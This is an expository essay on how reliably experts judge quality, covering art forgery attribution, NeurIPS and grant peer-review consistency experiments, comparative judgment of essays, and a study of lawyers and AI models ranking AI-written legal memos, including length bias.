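Suppose an expert could measure how unlike two pictures are, and accepts a new picture if it is within 10 points of an accepted Vermeer. The first forgery is 9 points from the nearest genuine Vermeer, so he accepts it. The second is 18 points from the nearest genuine Vermeer but 9 from the first forgery, so he accepts that too. When the first is exposed, the second is no longer within 10 points of any accepted Vermeer. The expert's eyesight is the same, but he now has the known van Meegerens as a new group of examples to compare the second picture with, and he sees that it belongs with them.

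Another common explanation is that the faces look like faces of the 1930s. People at the time didn't notice because the pictures around them had the same look, and the resemblance became visible as fashions changed. On this view, the forgeries would have started to look odd even if van Meegeren had never confessed. The two explanations are compatible, and the confession came so soon after the sales that the historical record isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

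The forgeries probably also seem more obvious in hindsight than they are. Even after the confession and the laboratory tests, the Belgian restorer Jean Decoen maintained that the Emmaus was a real Vermeer. But Duveen's agent had recognized it as a fake without needing Goodman's second group of examples or a change in fashion.

### Morelli's ears and fingernails

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian trained in medicine, tried in the 1870s to base attribution on something more definite than an expert's impression. Writing as a fictitious Russian, Ivan Lermolieff, he told readers to ignore a picture's overall effect and look at earlobes, fingernails and the shape of hands. A pupil or copyist takes care over a famous smile but paints an ear in his own habitual way, just as the master painted ears in his. Morelli published drawings of the ears and hands typical of different painters so that readers could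 make their own comparisons.

Morelli's best-known success was attributing a sleeping Venus in Dresden to Giorgione. The gallery had catalogued it as a copy of a lost Titian. Most scholars came to agree with Morelli, though many think Titian finished the painting. But Morelli could also point to a sixteenth-century description of such a picture by Giorgione, so the attribution didn't rest on anatomical details alone.

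Max Friedländer, a German art historian who trusted first impressions, suspected that Morelli recognized painters at sight like everyone else and cited the ears afterwards to persuade people. Even if Friedländer was right, the ears might still be useful, as the key in the cask was useful to people who couldn't taste the iron. Morelli didn't test this, but one could give novices his drawings of ears and count how many securely documented pictures they attributed correctly, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with chick sexing.

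A forger can also learn from a published list what to copy. Morelli's details identified painters because nobody was paying attention to such details, and a forger who had read him would paint the ears carefully. But other people can check a stated test and add new tests, which they can't do with Bredius's impression. Van Meegeren had used a resin to harden his paint so that it would pass the alcohol test, and Coremans's chemists then looked for the resin.

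In the 1960s the American scientist Bernard Keisch added a test based on radioactivity. White lead paint contains a radioactive form of lead that halves about every 22 years, and refining removes most of the radium that would replenish it. After three centuries, almost all of the radioactive lead beyond what the remaining radium replenishes would have decayed. Keisch found far too much left in the Emmaus for Vermeer to have painted it. Van Meegeren couldn't have prepared for this test, because it didn't exist when he chose his paints.

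## Conference and grant committees that judged the same work twice

Keisch could measure the lead in a painting, but no laboratory test shows whether a research paper is good. Conference organizers can at least test whether a second committee would make the same decisions, as NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did in 2014 and 2021. Its decisions matter for researchers' careers because computer scientists often publish their work only at conferences.

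At least three NeurIPS reviewers read each paper, score it and write comments. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair who oversees the process recommends accepting or rejecting it.

### Two committees for each paper

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random to be judged by two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but the reviewers didn't. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

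Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that two committees judged the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% on average.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They again duplicated a tenth of the submissions, but this time formed a separate pair of committees for each paper. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between the two copies. None of the chairs or reviewers knew that the paper had been duplicated.

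The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so random decisions at that rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for random decisions. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but its decisions were about as consistent as they were then.

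The 23.0% and the 50.6% describe the same decisions, but the first figure is lower because it includes all the papers that both committees rejected. It also counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, and random decisions would have led them to disagree on 38.7%.

The two committees reversed each other about a third less often than chance, for both acceptances and rejections. One committee would have accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected, compared with 22.7% if decisions had been random. Both figures are low because most papers are rejected, so the 14.9% doesn't show that committees are better at rejecting papers than at accepting them.

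The organizers later showed some area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and got replies about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the replies, the respondent called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed, not because their tastes differed. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

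### Less agreement about the best papers

NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees chose 29 and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, and random choice would have produced about one match. Each set rejected 13 of the papers the other had chosen.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective, by moving papers that the area chairs had marked as candidates for moving up or down.

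| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected | Same figure for random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The actual decisions were 35% better than chance. Accepting more papers would not have changed that figure, but accepting only 16.0% would have lowered it to 25%, and accepting only the highlighted papers would have lowered it to 8%. A conference that becomes more selective to protect its reputation may therefore choose papers more arbitrarily.

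Some of this decline would happen even if reviewers judged excellent papers as well as they judge ordinary ones, because a small error is enough to move a paper into or out of the top 3%. The two committees' average scores correlated at .586. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, that correlation would produce about seven matches among the highlighted papers. There were three, but with numbers this small the difference could be luck. It could also reflect how the highlights were chosen, since the chairs considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience as well as its scores.

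### Quality, offset and opinion

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. It treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = f + b + ε

- f belongs to the paper and is the same for all its reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence call it objective quality.
- b belongs to the reviewer and is the same for all the papers he reads. It is positive for a lenient reviewer and negative for a harsh one.
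- ε is what this reviewer thinks of this paper beyond what f and b predict.

The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε, so differences in how harshly reviewers scored accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. About half of the remaining variation was opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

The name "objective quality" overstates what f measures, because f includes anything that affects all reviewers in the same way. If every reviewer gave an extra point to papers with a lot of equations, f would include that point.

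After correcting for leniency, one reviewer's score should correlate with another's at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or .50. Averaging several reviewers should do better, because their individual opinions partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much better. If single scores correlate at r, then the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers should correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

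If single reviewers' scores correlate at .502, the averages of three reviewers' scores should correlate at 3 × .502 / (1 + 2 × .502), or .75. The two committees' average scores in 2014 correlated at .55. Cortes and Lawrence thought this fitted their model, but they compared it with the .50 for single reviewers, even though most of the committees' scores were averages of three or more.

The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the observed correlation has a standard error of .065 and is three standard errors below .75. Poor correction for leniency can't explain it either, because the model predicts .72 even with no correction.

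A better explanation is that reviewers on the same committee shared opinions that the other committee didn't. An area chair may choose reviewers who think alike, or reviewers' opinions may become more alike after they read each other's comments. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, and the model would count an opinion that all three shared as part of the paper's quality. Fitting the model was unlikely to reveal the mistake, because nine papers in ten had only one committee. To bring the prediction down to .55, about 0.34 of the 1.28 would have to be opinion shared only within a committee.

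Simulated review panels for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show how discussion could cause this. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was .08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to .67, but agreement between panels was −.05. Panel members had persuaded each other without moving closer to other panels' judgments. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion hardly changed the correlation between committees, which rose from .575 to .586.

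### Grant reviewers and restricted range

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had scientists review 25 applications and found no agreement among the reviewers. They concluded that an application's result depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a member of the team says that individual reviewers were consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

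Other writers have cited this study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that it can't support that conclusion, because the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Without the weak applications, the remaining ones differ less, so reliability falls even though the reviewers are just as careful.

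The NeurIPS figures show how large this effect can be. The top fifth of a bell curve has only about 22% of the variance of the whole curve. If Cortes and Lawrence had kept only the top fifth of papers by f, the variance of f would have fallen from 1.28 to about 0.28, and the correlation between single reviewers from .50 to .18. With a correlation that low and only 83 ratings, as in the NIH study, an estimate of zero is quite possible. Erosheva and colleagues put the plausible range for that study at 0 to .14. When they analyzed applications of all qualities from the NIH and another organization, they found reliabilities above .6.

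So reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, but a funder that can pay for only a fifth of its applications has to choose among the strong ones, where Pier and colleagues found no agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81% to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33% to 35% for the best. Greater expertise did not improve agreement. The reviewers' scores were closer together for the best applications, but small differences put them on opposite sides of the funding line.

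Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a somewhat wider range of applications. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, half of which the NIH had rejected at first and funded only after revision. About 26 people read each application. For the overall score, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only .2, and reaching .5 would have taken twelve reviewers. Unlike NIH panel members, the scientists did not discuss the applications, though the simulated panels give little reason to think that discussion would have helped.

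Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting the investigator's publications and past grants. Reviewers who count the same things will reach nearly the same answer, whether or not those counts predict who will do good research.

The largest and most recent of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between .18 and .29. Applications typically got three to five reviews, and averaging them raised the reliability to between .50 and .65. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach .75, a common threshold for good reliability. They would need more if reviewers on the same panel share errors.

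Choosing different reviewers or training them might not reduce disagreement much. Correcting every reviewer's scores for leniency or harshness would have reduced it by only about 1.5%, and reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than the others. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more things on which informed people can differ. The specialists may also have read the most complicated applications.

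*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports that experts reviewing a large set of applications for European Union research grants generally agreed closely, even before discussing them. But close scores don't guarantee high reliability. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers and also the lowest reliability for a single review. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their ranking.

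### Citations seven years later

Agreement between committees can't show that they chose the right papers. Cortes and Lawrence therefore used citations as a substitute measure of quality, counting how many the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was .05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was .22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

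Restricted range again explains part of the difference, because the accepted papers' scores varied less. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the conference takes the top quarter, and a higher score predicts the same gain in citations everywhere. A correlation of .22 among rejected papers would then imply about .15 among accepted ones. The observed .05 is about two standard errors lower, so reviewers may really have been worse at ranking the best papers, but the evidence isn't strong. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't trace almost half the rejected papers, which may have differed from the ones they found.

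Citations are a doubtful measure of merit, since they also depend on fashion and on how easy a paper is to follow. Reviewers' ratings of their confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of .25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. Reviewers were right to reward clarity, which was one of the conference's official criteria, but a clear paper can still be unimportant.

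Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistency doesn't imply correctness, since two committees that only counted references would agree almost perfectly. They would rather committees made different mistakes than the same ones. An author whose unusual paper meets an unsympathetic committee can then try another conference, but if every committee had the same prejudice, nobody would ever publish that kind of paper.

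AI reviewers would make this problem worse if every conference used the same model. A language model with its randomness turned off would give a paper almost the same score twice, even if the score depended mainly on how polished the abstract was. Conferences could compare the model's scores with a human committee's, but the committee's scores are noisy. If two committees' scores correlate at .55, a model that had learned their shared standard perfectly would correlate with either committee at only about .74. A model with a correlation near .55 would match a committee about as well as another committee does, but it might do so by picking up on the same surface features as the reviewers.

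### Co-authors who rank their own papers differently

Reviewers may disagree because one of them read the paper in a hurry or doesn't know the subject. Neither reason applies when authors judge their own work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who had submitted more than one paper to NeurIPS in 2021 to rank their submissions by scientific contribution, without discussing the ranking with co-authors.

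When two people had co-authored the same two papers and neither called them equal, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one 34% of the time. Co-authors therefore agreed with each other about as often as authors agreed with the conference.

Rastogi and colleagues think ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible. They also point out a problem with a proposal to adjust reviewers' scores using authors' rankings of their own papers, because the adjustment would depend on which author the conference asked.

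Authors supplied only 35.5% of the rankings the survey requested, and two papers by the same people may be unusually close in quality. The authors agreed 68% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so their judgments had something in common. If each pair has a right answer, their average accuracy was at most 84%. But the disagreement doesn't show whether there was no right answer or one that was hard to see. A faulty proof is faulty even if both authors like it, while the choice between a correct but minor result and a promising idea with weak experiments may depend on what each author values.

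If reviewers also differ mainly in what they value, a conference could reduce the disagreement by deciding for them what to value. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the program committee agree on how to combine the scores. This would help only to the extent that reviewers' preferences can be written down, and only if reviewers agree on the separate scores. Reviewers of the NIH applications that Forscher and colleagues studied already scored significance separately, but raising that score's reliability to .5 would have taken at least 17 reviewers.

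## Essays and legal memos judged in pairs and by written criteria

School examiners often mark with a rubric, a written list of criteria. They score each criterion separately and then combine the scores, much as Cortes and Lawrence wanted conference reviewers to do. In a 2004 conference paper called "Let's stop marking exams", the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing marks with a method called comparative judgment. An examiner reads two essays and says only which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each essay.

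Pollitt built on Thurstone's work. Examiners use a marking scale differently, so one may give 24 out of 40 to an essay that another gives 28. When they choose the better of two essays instead, a strict examiner and a lenient one can still agree, so strictness doesn't affect the comparison. The exam board also doesn't have to put its standard into words. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, recommend the method especially for work whose quality is hard to describe in a mark scheme.

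### How judges rank a pile of essays

The exam board first recruits judges, who are often experienced examiners, and usually gives them some training in which skills to look for. Software then shows each judge two essays at a time, and the judge clicks on the better one. The judges don't need to compare every possible pair, of which there are 11,175 for 150 essays. Each essay might be compared with a dozen others.

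When the judges have finished, the software fits the Bradley–Terry model and gives each essay a score. It can score even two essays that no judge compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. The scores have no natural zero, so the board still has to decide which scores deserve a pass.

Researchers then calculate a reliability coefficient. Each fitted score has a standard error, which is larger when the essay took part in fewer comparisons. If V is the variance of the fitted scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors, then

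reliability = (V − E) / V

If V is 4 and E is 1, for example, the reliability is .75. Under the model, three quarters of the spread in scores comes from differences between the essays and the rest comes from noise.

A Belgian team pooled 49 assessments in 2019 and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70 and 26 to 37 for .90. Since each comparison involves two essays, a set of 150 would need 750 to 1,050 comparisons to reach .70 and 1,950 to 2,775 to reach .90. As comparisons were added, reliability was more likely to level off when the judges were experts or the students' peers than when they were novices.

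The coefficient reflects both how consistent each judge is and how much the judges agree, because the scores become less certain when a judge contradicts herself or another judge. It doesn't measure validity, since judges who all preferred neat handwriting would also produce a high coefficient.

### When software chooses the pairs

Comparing a very good essay with a very bad one is mostly a waste of an examiner's time, because the result is obvious. Pollitt's adaptive version of the method therefore uses the results so far to pair essays that seem similar in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 judges compare 564 essays in this way and reported a reliability of .97. Supporters of the method contrast such figures with reliabilities of .6 to .7 for conventional marking.

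But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that choosing pairs adaptively can greatly inflate the reliability coefficient. They got values above .8 even from random data.

Suppose judges compare 16 essays by tossing a coin. After the first round, the software pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, and it keeps pairing essays with equal records in later rounds. After four rounds, one essay has won every time and another has lost every time, each against opponents whose records matched its own at the time. The model gives more credit for beating an essay that has itself beaten others, so it scores these two far apart. Because their scores are so different, the software doesn't pair them, although that comparison might have shown that neither was better. If it paired essays at random, lucky essays would often meet unlucky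 ones and lose half the time, which would bring their scores closer together.

A later experiment in Cambridge compared adaptive and random pairing on 150 essays from an English exam that 16-year-olds took in 2014. The reported reliability was .97 with adaptive pairs and .72 with random ones. When judges compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which gave a fairer estimate, the adaptive figure fell to .84. However, the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the students' other results.

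*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2022) acknowledges that Bramley had found a fault in the adaptive part of the method, even though the paper comes from Goldsmiths in London, where the method became a working tool. Whitehouse and Pollitt's ranking may still have been good, but a coefficient of .97 isn't much evidence that it was.

For a more direct check, researchers also split the judges into two groups, fit a separate scale to each group's choices, and correlate the two scales. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) discusses this check alongside the usual coefficient. It resembles what NeurIPS did with its two committees. The check works only if the software doesn't use one group's results to choose the other group's pairs.

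### Whether it helps to read two essays together

In comparative judgment, judges compare essays instead of scoring them, but each essay also gets many more judgments than in ordinary marking, and a statistical model combines them. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher worked out which of these differences mattered, using the same 150 essays.

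In an earlier study, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays. For each comparison in the experiment with random pairs, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that a single examiner had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random. They then fitted scores to these made-up comparisons in the usual way and checked how well the scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments.

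The made-up comparisons predicted those results about as well as the real ones did. Both marks in each pair came from the same examiner, so her strictness canceled out, as it does in a real comparison. The made-up comparisons lacked only the chance to look at the two essays together, which made no noticeable difference. But the other results were available for fewer than 130 students, so the study could have missed a small benefit from seeing the essays together.

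*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) also criticises researchers for treating the psychology behind the method superficially. Supporters of the method say that people are better at comparing things than at judging one thing alone, but Thurstone's theory supports this only under some conditions. One of the method's main benefits, removing differences in strictness between examiners, can also be achieved by adjusting ordinary marks for the examiner who gave them. When Benton and Gallacher made such an adjustment, single marks predicted other results as well as adaptive comparisons did, though still not as well as random comparisons.

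Judges took 3.5 minutes to compare a pair of essays, while examiners' own estimates imply that marking one essay took about 7 minutes. Since each comparison covers two essays, judging an essay this way took about a quarter of the time. (A blog has claimed that judges can compare exam essays in 23 seconds, but with essays this long they would have to read almost 3,000 words a minute.) But each essay was in more than 13 comparisons, so the whole exercise took about as much examiner time as marking every essay three times, and its scores predicted other results only about as well as scores from marking every essay twice.

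Judges who give no reasons may also rely more on surface features that correlate with quality. Pollitt himself found, in a study of English speaking tests on video, that a candidate's looks, personality and nationality had some influence on judges. Benton and Gallacher checked for a bias toward long essays. In both comparisons and marks, very short essays scored badly and very long ones did no better than those of average length. The judges had marked this exam before, so they may have been applying its mark scheme from memory. Judges who have never used a mark scheme could be more influenced by length.

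### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Benton and Gallacher could check essay scores against the students' other results. In mathematics, Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis (2015) correlated comparative judgments with conventional exam marks. A high correlation would suggest that the two methods measure much the same thing, although judges and examiners could both be favoring the same surface features.

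Legal work offers no such check, because whether a brief wins depends on the facts and the law as well as on its quality. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to set the quality of the work in advance, then tested whether comparisons or rubrics could recover the intended quality.

They took 30 tasks from a benchmark made by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The tasks imitate the work of a large commercial firm, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client who is being sued, or rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favor. Experienced lawyers had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Most criteria award points for something the work should contain, and others deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

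Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work. For each version, the researchers prompted it to aim for the same level, excellent, good or intermediate, on all six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for each task, so two lawyers rarely saw exactly the same text.

They deliberately made the levels hard to tell apart. When another model, GPT-5.4, compared neighboring levels, it preferred the supposedly better version 69% of the time for excellent against good and 67% for good against intermediate. Other ways of varying quality had raised this rate to as much as 90%, but the comparisons might then have been too easy to test anything.

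The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Each lawyer saw the tasks in random order and could skip unfamiliar ones. Lawyers alternated between the two methods, scoring three versions (one from each level) with the rubric for one task, then comparing the three versions in pairs for the next. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

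| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | .908 | .150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, a judgment in the first row is a pair of total scores from one lawyer, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing would score 50% on the first measure and average 0 on the second.

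### How 67% becomes .908

The two measures of success use the same judgments, but the first counts them individually and the second pools them, which makes a modest advantage look much larger. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. If the chance is only 54.2%, a majority will choose it about 64% of the time.

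Yang and colleagues got similar results when, instead of taking votes, they pooled the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and averaged the rubric scores. The pooled comparisons ranked the higher level first in 93% of tasks for good against intermediate, 83% for excellent against good, and 97% for excellent against intermediate. The averaged rubric scores did so in 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks, respectively.

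The second measure, a rank correlation, can take only four values when there are three levels and no ties. It is 1 if the order is right, .5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, −.5 if the best level comes last or the worst comes first with the other two in order, and −1 if the order is reversed. If 25 of the 30 tasks were ordered perfectly and the other five each had one neighboring pair swapped, the average would be .917, close to the .908 that comparisons achieved.

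The relevant measure depends on how someone plans to use the judgments. A company ranking AI systems can collect thousands of comparisons and average them, so the pooled figure is relevant. A partner who asks one colleague which of two drafts is better should expect something closer to 67%.

Individual lawyers also didn't agree much. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time, so there is little sign that the lawyers shared any preferences beyond a weak tendency to choose the higher level. But they usually read different versions, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between those texts.

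### The rubrics' missing differences

Not all the work got high marks, and the lawyers' scores were widely spread, so uniformly high scores don't explain why the rubrics failed. Penalties weren't the main cause either, since removing them hardly changed the ranking.

The individual criteria mostly failed to distinguish the levels. Yang and colleagues found that work from different levels received equal points on the same criterion about three quarters of the time. The excellent version got more points than the intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time, so the totals lawyers got by adding up these scores combined a small useful difference with a lot of noise.

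The rubrics also covered some of the six dimensions much better than others. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the dimensions, but most of these matched completeness. For example, a criterion might check whether a memo mentions that a merger needs shareholder approval. An intermediate memo that mentions this gets the same point as an excellent memo that also explains what the approval means for the client.

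This weakens the result as evidence against rubrics. If two memos both contain what the client needs, they may deserve equal points. The criteria came from lawyers describing good answers to a task, whereas the levels came from a prompt asking for more or less of six general virtues. A rubric written for those virtues might recover the levels better. Yang and colleagues say so, and they have released the data so that others can try.

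They suggest two reasons why comparing might work better in general. It may demand less of a judge, or it may let lawyers use knowledge of persuasion and strategy that they can't easily list. The second explanation fits the results poorly, because one would expect the most experienced lawyers to have the most such knowledge and so benefit most from comparing. Comparing had an advantage of 18.7 percentage points among lawyers with four to seven years' experience, but only 5.0 points among those with at least 20, who favored the higher level in just 55.7% of their comparisons.

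That senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be partly chance. They may also have been right to disagree, because a prompt to an AI system defined the better level, and a lawyer who has read memos for 25 years may prefer one that gets to the point.

### Making the weaker memo longer

In all 30 tasks, the excellent versions were longer on average than the good ones, which were longer than the intermediate ones. The higher-level version was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Always choosing the longer document would therefore have picked the higher-level version more often than any lawyer in the study did.

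The lawyers clearly weren't doing that, since they picked the higher level only 66.9% of the time. They also weren't much more likely to pick it when the gap in length was larger. But because quality and length were so closely tied, it was impossible to tell from the original judgments what the lawyers were responding to.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them pairs they had judged before, but replaced the lower-level memo in each pair with a longer one at the same level. The replacement was meant to be longer than the excellent memo by as many words as the original had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the original weaker one had 1,400, the replacement would have about 2,600.

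In 300 such comparisons, the share choosing the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers supposed that being longer had helped the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

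Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%. The model predicts that lawyers would have picked the excellent version 57.0% of the time if both versions had been the same length.

The 57.0% isn't comparable to the 54.2% that rubrics achieved, because it comes from 12 lawyers and a chosen set of pairs, and the researchers didn't reverse the lengths for rubric scoring. A rubric that rewards completeness may also favor longer work.

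Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole 66% to bias. A better legal memo often covers an exception or explains a second consequence, which takes more words. Telling a model to write a much longer memo may also have led it to add useful analysis, in which case lawyers who switched to the longer version were responding to an improvement. To settle this, someone would have to lengthen memos without adding anything useful and see whether lawyers still preferred them.

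A model given only surface features, such as word counts, sentence lengths, reading difficulty and numbers of headings, predicted the lawyers' choices on new tasks better than chance. Researchers who study votes on chatbot answers had already tried to correct for a similar preference for length.

### AI judges and professional benchmarks

The researchers also had eight language models judge the lawyers' tasks, and all eight recovered the intended levels better by comparing pairs than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons and the lawyers did so in 66.9%, but this doesn't show that the model judges legal work better. An earlier model from the same company wrote the work, and the judge may have recognized what that model does when told to be excellent. A preference for longer work would also have raised its score.

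GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with rubrics, favoring the higher level only 42.7% of the time. It gave excellent work more positive points than intermediate work, an average of 10.3 against 9.4, but it also deducted more in penalties, 3.0 points against 1.9, so the excellent work scored slightly lower overall. The excellent versions were nearly twice as long as the intermediate ones, which gave the model more text to find faults in. Without penalties, excellent work had a higher average score than intermediate work in 83% of tasks, compared with 37% when penalties were included.

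Companies that test AI on professional work use both methods. Harvey's benchmark, a Thomson Reuters system and Vals AI's legal reports use rubrics. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks from law and other professions, professionals compare pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. Hiding the source prevents a lawyer from marking down a memo just because a machine wrote it. The memo's length could still affect the judgment, so a benchmark of this kind also needs a check like the one with reversed lengths.

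### Paintings that experts rated and compared

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise judgments with simple ratings rather than with rubrics written for each task. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 pictures in three panels of five, one each for flower-and-bird paintings, landscapes and figures. Each specialist rated 50 pictures from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, each compared 612 pairs of those pictures on the same five dimensions, with ties allowed.

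The researchers turned each specialist's comparisons into a ranking and measured how well the five rankings matched, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement averaged .795 for comparisons and .697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

That test favors comparisons, because each picture was in about 24 of them but got only one rating from each specialist on each dimension. For a fairer test based on individual judgments, Zhao and colleagues used each specialist's ratings to infer which picture in a pair the specialist would choose as better. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the specialists' agreement was .373 when they compared pictures directly and .306 when their choices were inferred from ratings. Direct comparison still had an advantage, though it was smaller in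 absolute terms than in the earlier test.

Benton and Gallacher had found no benefit in seeing two essays together. But their essays were marked out of 40, while a painting could get only five different scores, so many paintings must have tied even when a specialist could see a difference between them. The specialists also used the scale very differently, with one giving scores of 1 or 5 only 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. And they rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the pictures, which may have made their comparisons more careful.

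Comparing the paintings took about 108 hours in total, and rating them took about 7. The lawyers' result seems to be the opposite because the studies required very different numbers of judgments. Three memos make only three pairs, while 50 paintings make 1,225, and the specialists compared half of those. Ranking many items by comparison can therefore take a long time even when each comparison is quick.

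Comparisons also can't show whether any of the paintings are good. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores mean anything, so the best picture in a poor collection can get the same score as the best in a museum. Zhao and colleagues solved this by finding a few pictures that the specialists had rated almost identically and using them to fix the scale. Comparisons then determined the order of the other pictures. Two ways of fitting the scores gave nearly the same results with these fixed points, but disagreed much more about the scores without them.

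### The case for rubrics

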